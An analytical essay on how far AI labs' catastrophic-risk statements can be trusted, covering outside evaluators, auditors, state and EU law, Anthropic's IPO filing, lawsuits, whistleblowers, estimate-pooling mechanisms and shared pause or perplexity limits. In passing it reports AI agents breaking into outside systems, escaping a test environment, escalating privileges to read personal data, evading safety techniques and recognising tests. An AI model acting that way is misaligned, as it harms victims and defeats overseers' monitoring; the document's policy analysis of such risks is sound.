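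Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

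His point about authority is hard to dispute. His point about closeness is a reason for suspicion, but METR's record counts against that suspicion. METR told readers in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company had said it had not reached. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence could easily have found excuses to leave out both criticisms. Still, METR needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next study, and readers cannot tell whether it softened any criticisms for that reason.

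### Auditors by the end of December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may make outside checks more common. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start without a standard to audit against.

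An auditor usually checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy required. This works well for checking whether the filters were running, but much less well for judging whether the risk is low, because a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still reach the wrong answer.

Who pays the auditor also matters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates.

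The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013). Factories there had always chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI labs could copy the random assignment and central fund fairly easily, but repeating the measurements would be harder because it requires a second team with the same access.

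### What a grade for a safety framework measures

Several outside organisations grade labs without special access. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index graded seven companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies' policies identify, measure and reduce risks, and assign responsibility for doing so.

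These grades are based on what companies publish and what they say about themselves. One question in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) questionnaire for its 2025 index asked whether companies had commissioned outside tests before release. OpenAI said it had, and named METR, Apollo Research and others as testers of its o3 model. A competitor could confirm this by asking the testers, but OpenAI's answer does not show how dangerous o3 was.

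A lab with an excellent safety policy could outscore a lab with no policy, even if the first lab's model is dangerous and the second's is harmless. A rival can therefore learn something from a grade about how a lab would judge risk, but not what the lab concluded. Ratings are most useful for detecting when a lab changes its standards, because graders compare the same documents every year and can see when a commitment has been removed.

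### After a break-in

People can often reach firmer conclusions by investigating a past event than by forecasting a future one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, METR published a note on what questions an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer, what access it might need and how to share the results. In August, METR briefly investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

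Investigators can use the logs to establish what the agents did and in what order, whether they worked together, and what they wrote in their reasoning at each step. They can then check the lab's account against the logs and also against the victim's records, which the lab does not control. Apollo adds that the incident happened well before the final version of the model existed, so testing that version could not have prevented it.

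An inquiry is less useful for estimating how often something similar will happen, because the rate depends on what one counts. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Most of the 481 million probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach an outside system, so including them makes the rate look reassuringly small. A rival would need to know how many runs offered that opportunity, which is much harder to establish than the sequence of events in a single case.

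### Too few reviewers, and questions they cannot settle

METR appears in nearly every example here and is now embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sharing a reviewer makes it easier for labs to compare themselves with each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so differences between the four results owe less to differences between reviewers. But if METR has a blind spot, it will miss the same problem at every lab, and several clean reviews will provide little more assurance than one.

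Outside review is limited less by money than by a shortage of people who can judge a frontier lab's research, whom the labs also want to hire. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team cannot repeat a study if only six people may see its data.

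Each reviewer also adds another way for secrets to leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and, in a later incident, had probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a lab that wanted to redact more could cite the incidents as a reason.

Even a reviewer with complete access may not be able to settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. They were assessing the speed of research, which they could measure against several years of data, but nobody has data on catastrophes.

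Testers can try to show that harmful behaviour is rare, but this takes a very large number of tests. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n cases. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence therefore takes about three million clean tests, and a company may run its model far more often than that in a day. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must not be able to tell the difference. In its August assessment, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, more tests of the same kind would raise a reviewer's confidence without making the conclusion more likely to be true.

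## Do legal duties make risk statements more believable?

Outside reviewers can check a lab's claims only as far as the lab gives them access. The law can instead penalize false claims. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, worked out how much this helps by adding a penalty for lying to the standard model of cheap talk, where lying has no direct consequences.

As before, the lab knows the level of risk, θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and wants its rival to be more cautious than is best for the rival. The bias, b, measures how much more. But a lab that claims a risk of m now faces a penalty of k(m − θ)², so doubling the size of a lie quadruples the penalty. The severity, k, sets the size of the penalty relative to what the lab loses when its rival chooses the wrong level of caution. The penalty might be a fine, the work of faking evidence or a dislike of lying.

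### What a lab says as lying gets more expensive

With a bias of 0.3, ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing. Kartik's formulas give these results as the penalty rises:

| Severity of the penalty (k) | What a lab claims if the true risk is 0.1 | Risks that the rival can work out exactly | Rival's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 1 | None | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | Below 0.20 | 0.043 |
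| 1 | 0.28 | Below 0.60 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.17 | Below 0.88 | 0.0001 |

A very small penalty has no effect, because every lab still claims the maximum. With k = 1, labs still exaggerate and incur the penalty, but they don't deceive their rivals, because a rival that hears 0.28 can work out that the true figure is 0.1. Labs keep exaggerating because rivals expect it. If a lab truthfully reported 0.1, its rival would infer a risk of about 0.015.

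Labs also can't exaggerate past the top of the scale. With k = 1, a lab that knows the risk is just under 0.6 claims about 0.88, and every lab that knows the risk is higher than that claims 1. A heavier penalty shrinks this group but never eliminates it.

The pattern is reversed for a lab that wants to look safe. A rival can infer the actual risk from the lab's admissions of danger. But labs with low and very low risks all claim to have none, so a rival learns least from a claim that the risk is very low.

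In Kartik's model, the lab can also stay silent or speak vaguely without a penalty. His result still holds if the listener assumes whatever the lab would least like it to believe. A rival that knows the lab wants to alarm it should treat silence as a risk of 0, and "between 0.1 and 0.3" as 0.1. As with disclosure, a rival can't do this if it doesn't know whether the lab wants to overstate or understate the risk. To correct for the exaggeration, it would also need a good idea of both the bias and the penalty.

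### California's ban on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains the closest thing to Kartik's penalty. It bars developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage it. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

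As written, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which applies to the larger developers and goes up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone probably belongs in the first row of the table, but a public finding that a lab had lied about catastrophic risk would hurt the lab much more.

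There is little public record of enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A dispute about how dangerous a model is would be harder to settle than this one, which depended on how to interpret what a company had promised.

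A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law partly prevents this by requiring the larger developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. Lawyers review these documents before they are published. The law doesn't require anyone to give interviews, so the commenter's worry is most plausible for unscripted remarks.

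### New York, Brussels and the locked filing cabinet

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and these penalties also cover false statements. But the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it put no legal pressure on what labs said in 2026.

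The European Union requires more detail. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model, with estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are. They may give these estimates in words instead of numbers.

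Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies for, among other things, giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate all year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

A rival lab can read only some of these documents:

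| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (California, and New York from 2027) | Anyone, with redactions |
| Risk summary for a newly released model (California) | Anyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from a lab's own use of its models (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident reports (California, and New York from 2027) | State officials |
| Full model reports (EU code) | The AI Office; others may get a summary |
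| Serious incident reports (EU) | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |
| Stock-market filing (US securities law) | Anyone |

A rival would most like to see the confidential documents. California's summaries of internal use can cover models that nobody outside the lab has heard of. Its definition of a critical incident, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A competitor about to train a similar model would want to know about such an incident within days. California plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these will come too late for most launch decisions.

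A lab can tell a regulator confidentially that its model looks dangerous without frightening customers or helping competitors, so it has less reason to understate the risk. But rivals benefit only if the regulator acts on the report or passes on a warning.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law created something close to a natural experiment in autumn 2026, when Anthropic described the same dangers both with and without heavy liability. In September, The State of AI, a small news site, observed that the company had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk, but that its officers and directors would soon have to sign a document about it.

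Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Under American law, investors who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in the final version without proving intent to deceive. They can recover up to the offering price, which totaled about $81 billion for Anthropic's base offering, or roughly 80,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

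Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic risk remained in its IPO filing after legal review. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an acknowledgement that people inside the company share the concern. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. But the filing's tone and emphasis differ from those of Dario Amodei's essays and interviews.

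| Subject | What Amodei has said elsewhere | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% to 25% | It could happen; no figure |
| Speed of progress | AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Models may improve faster than safety measures, which could hurt the business |
| Slowing down | The industry must moderate its pace | By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic won't do this alone |
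| AI that improves itself | The law should set a speed limit | By Mowshowitz's reading, it is the core of the business plan |

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because the law behind such filings is meant to protect people who buy shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage in which inadequate safety measures harm the business by leading to incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation.

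Mowshowitz read the filing as telling investors that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. A rival that had trusted the filing over the essays, as the more honest account, would have been surprised. Investors want to hear that the company will keep up, and a cautious lawyer doesn't promise them sacrifices the company may not make or warn of ones it hasn't yet decided on.

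### Why the list is long and has no numbers

In Kartik's model, a lab loses by either overstating or understating a risk. Liability to investors mostly discourages understatement, because shareholders sue over harms the company didn't mention, not over warnings that failed to come true. If a paragraph about a possible harm costs $5,000 to write and could defeat a $1 billion claim, it is worth including whenever the chance of that harm is above 1 in 200,000. A reader can therefore infer very little from seeing a risk disclosed.

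Stating a probability, however, can hurt the company whether the number is high or low. A 20% chance of catastrophe might scare off buyers. If the company published 2% and a plaintiff later found an internal email with an estimate of 20%, the email would be strong evidence that the company had misled people. American rules require companies to describe important risks but not to put a number on each, so the lawyers leave the numbers out.

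The survival of the extinction warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe it. Suppose a rival starts out 50% confident that those leaders are seriously worried. Suppose also that worried leaders would include the warning 95% of the time, and that unworried leaders would include it 80% of the time because their colleagues had already said such things in public. Seeing the warning would then raise the rival's confidence only to 54%.

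The factual parts of the filing are more useful. In 2021 and 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for presenting a data problem as a possibility after it had already happened. Companies therefore have good reason to disclose real incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors its models had broken into systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

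Of the statements that securities law compelled, Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for faster AI research was probably the most valuable to a rival, because it reported a determination the company had actually made.

### Executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the industry's own words against it. The complaint begins with the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and lists later incidents, such as a false report that a model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

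The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they rely on these incidents and on the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could someday destroy humanity. The practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). When that article appeared, a day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

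The suit may fail for reasons unrelated to the warnings. California lets private plaintiffs use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry. Even an unsuccessful suit shows executives that their statements can be used against them. In an ordinary negligence case, a public warning helps prove that the company foresaw the harm. Warning customers about a dangerous product can protect its maker against their claims, but it does little against claims by bystanders, who never agreed to the risk.

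Lawyers who notice this will advise executives to say less. They may also tell staff not to write down their fears, which would be worse, because outside evaluators and the company's own board depend on those records. Candid warnings lack the protection that American evidence law gives to safety improvements. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements.

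Still, a moderate legal risk could make warnings more believable, for the same reason a costly delay could. Suppose warning the public is worth 10 to a worried lab, which hopes to slow its rivals, and 4 to an unworried one, which likes to seem powerful. If the expected legal cost of a warning is 2, both labs give one. If the cost is 7, only the worried lab does, so a rival can believe it. If the cost is 12, neither lab gives one. Nobody sets these costs to make warnings believable, and a single large verdict could move an industry from the first case to the third.

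Meta is a defendant in the November suit even though Mark Zuckerberg has played down the danger, so an executive's silence would not necessarily have kept the company out of court. Amodei, whose warnings are among the best known, still wants to keep liability. In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not excuse them. This position could be expensive for Anthropic, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation.

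### Employees who think a statement is false

Prosecutors can rarely tell from outside that a lab has misstated its risks, so they depend on insiders. Senate Bill 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

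A false public statement about catastrophic risk breaks the act, so the act's whistleblower protections cover employees in the protected group who report one. An earlier draft listed false or misleading statements about risk management as a separate ground for protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. An engineer or press officer outside the protected group has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the government.

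Since Anthropic's shares began trading, its employees have also been able to take complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report.

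These rules help rivals mainly by deterring labs from lying, because the American rules send employees to an official rather than a newspaper or a competitor. The strength of the deterrent depends on the penalty. Suppose protection raises the chance that a lie is exposed from 5% to 40%. With a $1 million penalty, the expected cost of lying rises from $50,000 to $400,000, which a large lab would barely notice. With a $1 billion penalty, it rises from $50 million to $400 million.

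### Can a probability be a lie?

All these laws work best on statements of fact. A court can establish whether a lab ran a test, how many transcripts it searched and whether a filter was switched on. If a lab claimed in a risk report that its filters covered everyone, when in fact they had missed contractors, as Anthropic's filters did, the claim would be false. The lab would argue that it had believed the claim, and a court could then ask whether it was reasonable to believe it without checking the logs.

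A statement like "We think the risk is 2%" is much harder to punish. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's opinion that its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Investors can still win if the speaker didn't believe the opinion, or misled them by leaving out facts about its basis. So a lab that announced 2% could be liable if it had run no relevant tests, or if its own safety team had told it the figure was indefensible. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably has much the same effect.

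A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether a lab's risk estimate was honest, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, such as emails or an internal poll. This gives a lab a reason not to poll its employees. If 200 employees who had read the full risk report gave a median estimate of 15%, the lab could hardly keep saying the risk was 2%.

A lab would have less room for evasion if it had to forecast smaller, more frequent events. Suppose it had to publish 100 forecasts a year of events such as unauthorised access by its agents or failures of its monitoring, and gave each a 5% chance. If the forecasts were honest and accurate and the events were independent, the chance of 20 or more happening would be less than one in a million. A regulator could punish the lab for such a record without reading anyone's emails. But a lab might forecast minor incidents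 well and still be wrong about extinction, and it could still distort its extinction estimate at little legal risk.

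## Could labs combine their estimates without trusting each other?

The law can punish a lab more easily for misstating a fact than for misstating a probability. Labs that want to pool their estimates therefore need a method that still works when some of them misreport. Suppose five labs value a step at −1.6, −1.2, −1, −0.6 and +0.4, and will take it only if the combined value is above zero. The mean is −0.8, so they hold back. But if the last lab reports +5, the mean rises to +0.12 and the step goes ahead, so one lab has overruled the other four, as in the unilateralist's curse.

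The median, or middle value, is −1 whether the last lab reports +0.4 or +5,000. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed rules of this kind in 1980. If each lab wants the combined figure to be as close as possible to its own estimate, no lab can gain by misreporting when the group uses the median. The optimistic lab is already above the median, so a different report from it could only lower the result, away from what the lab wants, or leave it unchanged.

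This protection reduces accuracy somewhat. The median is above zero exactly when most of the labs' values are, so in the original five-lab model it gives the same 3% chance of a harmful launch as the majority vote. The mean gives 1.3% if every lab reports honestly. The median also performs badly when one lab knows much more than the rest. Suppose four labs value a launch at +0.2, +0.3, +0.5 and +0.6, while the fifth has watched a similar model try to escape and honestly reports −10. The mean is −1.68, but the median is +0.3, so the launch goes ahead.

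### Voting against the evidence

Moulin's result applies to labs that each want the group to adopt their own figure. Labs that share a goal and differ only in their information have another reason to misreport. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voters in this position may rationally vote against their own evidence, and Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the idea to juries in 1998.

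Suppose no one can launch unless all five labs approve. A launch is as likely to be safe as dangerous, each lab's tests are right 75% of the time, and the labs consider blocking a safe launch as bad as allowing a dangerous one. A lab whose tests indicate danger knows that its vote matters only if the other four approve. If those four vote honestly, the evidence is four good results against one bad one, which makes the launch 96% likely to be safe. The lab should therefore approve it.

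If every lab reasoned this way, a lab's approval would give no information about its result. In equilibrium, a lab with a bad result approves about 57% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest votes | 10% | 90% |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.1% | 24% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 14% | 57% |

With strategic voters, giving every lab a veto does worse than a majority vote on both counts, even though it seems more cautious. Under majority rule, a lab's vote matters only when the others split two against two, so the lab can vote according to its own test results.

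The right majority depends on how the labs weigh launching a dangerous system against holding back a safe one. If they wanted to be 90% sure of safety before launching, a lab casting the tie-breaking vote would be only 75% sure even with a good result, so it would vote no. Requiring four approvals out of five would make it sensible again for each lab to vote according to its own result. Labs that disagree about how much risk to accept will also disagree about which rule to use.

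In an experiment published in 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many subjects voted against their own information under a unanimity rule. Voters with the same goal can avoid this by discussing their evidence first, but rival labs would have to trust what the others told them.

### Paying for accuracy

An organiser could instead reward labs for honest figures by using a proper scoring rule, which gives a lab its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. Under the best-known rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, a forecaster who reports a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A lab that believes the risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.0900 if it reports 10% and 0.0964 if it reports 2%. Misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference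 between the reported and believed probabilities, here 0.08² = 0.0064.

This is a weak incentive for a company with a product to sell. If reporting 2% would win approval for a launch worth $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have to be over $156 billion to keep the lab honest.

For extinction, the rule gives a lab an incentive to report zero risk, whatever it believes. Nobody would collect a penalty after extinction, so the lab would only ever pay the q² owed if the world survives, which is nothing if it reports zero. And if a high estimate leads the group to cancel the launch, nobody finds out whether the estimate was right.

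Prediction markets have the same weakness. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and a price of 10 cents suggests a 10% chance. A contract on human extinction would be worthless even to someone certain it would happen. Traders can get around this by paying the person who predicts extinction up front, to be repaid if it doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But this is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone might accept just because they needed cash. If a market decided whether a lab could launch, the lab could sell contracts until the price implied an acceptable risk, and treat its losses as a cost of launching.

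### Scoring answers against each other

Some methods don't require waiting for the event. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores each report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each lab's test of it is right 80% of the time. If a lab's test indicates danger, the lab should expect a 68% chance that a second lab's test will too. If its test indicates safety, it should put that chance at 32%. The organiser converts each lab's report into the matching forecast and scores it with Brier's rule, using the second lab's report as the outcome.

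If the second lab is honest, a lab with a bad result expects a penalty of 0.22 for admitting it and 0.35 for hiding it. But if both labs report "safe" whatever they find, each gets a penalty of only 0.10, so they would do better by agreeing to lie. The organiser must also know beforehand how accurate the tests are and how common dangerous models are, but the labs disagree about both. And a lab far ahead of its rivals may see a danger that their tests can't detect. Since it expects them to report "safe", it would expect a larger penalty for reporting the danger than for hiding it.

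Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know any of this. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose a lab asks its staff whether the risk is above 10%. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, a "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and a "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. An honest answer has the better expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is above 10% will expect more yes answers than the rest of the group does, and so will expect the share of yes answers to exceed the average prediction.

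The original version needs many respondents, so it suits a lab's workforce better than a group of five labs, though later researchers have adapted it for small groups. The method can reveal what people believe about a one-time event, but not whether they are right. An employee whose shares depend on the next launch may also not care about the reward.

### Hiding who said what

Anonymity removes some of the reasons to lie. In a variant of a method that Stanley Warner devised in 1965, each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" after heads and tells the truth after tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of the staff really think the answer is yes. No single "yes" can get anyone into trouble. The estimate is noisier than one from asking directly. With 200 employees, the standard error is about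 7 percentage points instead of 3.

The company itself has no such protection, since a plaintiff could still quote the total. Anonymity also works poorly among five labs, because readers could often guess which one gave the highest estimate.

Encryption can hide each lab's figure even from the organiser. Suppose three labs put the risk at 5%, 10% and 30%. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

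| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's estimate | 41 | −60 | 24 | 5 |
| Lab B's estimate | −33 | 70 | −27 | 10 |
| Lab C's estimate | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Sum that each lab publishes | 20 | 18 | 7 | 45 |

The published sums total 45, so the mean is 15%, and no lab has seen another's estimate. Employers in Boston have used related methods to calculate the city's gender pay gap without revealing their payrolls.

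Such a calculation would let a lab contribute an alarming estimate without giving its rivals a document they could leak. But it would also hide false figures. The lab that reported +5 in the first example could do so again, and this time nobody would know which lab to suspect. Labs could use more complicated encryption to compute a median instead, which would limit how much one false figure could distort the result.

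### Stopping when a model fails a test

None of these methods gives a lab with billions at stake a strong reason to be honest about extinction. Labs could instead agree to act on something they can all observe. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme in 2023:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
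3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. Researchers find out why the model failed and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The pause would also cover publishing related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already in use. Developers can't restrict access to models whose weights anyone can download, so the scheme would rule out open release of the most advanced models. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. One relies on public pressure, another on an agreement between developers, a third on one auditor shared by several developers, and the fourth on law.

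A shared pause would ease the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because a lab whose model fails would not fall behind if everyone stopped. But a lab that is already behind might welcome a failure that would stop its rivals, so those rivals would want someone else to confirm the result. A shared auditor could do that and notify the other labs, which might also avoid some of the antitrust problems of an agreement between competitors.

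The scheme lets any one lab stop the rest, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of labs. If five labs each test four harmless models a year and 2% of these tests wrongly indicate danger, there is a 33% chance of at least one unnecessary pause that year. A higher threshold for declaring a model dangerous would prevent some of these pauses but miss more dangerous models. Alaga and Schuett leave the threshold open and call it one of the hardest parts of the scheme to define.

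The choice of threshold still depends on the labs' beliefs, because a lab that thinks the risk is small will want a higher one. But the labs can choose it before anyone knows whose model will fail, when each has less reason to distort its view. They could also each propose a threshold and adopt the median, so that no lab could gain much by proposing an extreme one.

### A limit based on predicting text

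On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token, a word or piece of a word, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower values of either measure are better.

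Pachocki expected new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and that these limits could be loosened as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

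Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, measured on part of the company's own code, and acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A lab would have taken 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, so the labs would have little time to correct a limit set slightly too low.

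Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. His most striking evidence concerned OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures, in which the capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

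| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The difference in capability came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that stage, so limiting it would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

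OpenAI's figures support Kaplan on this point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.2, so a limit might restrain labs more in 2027 than it would have in 2024.

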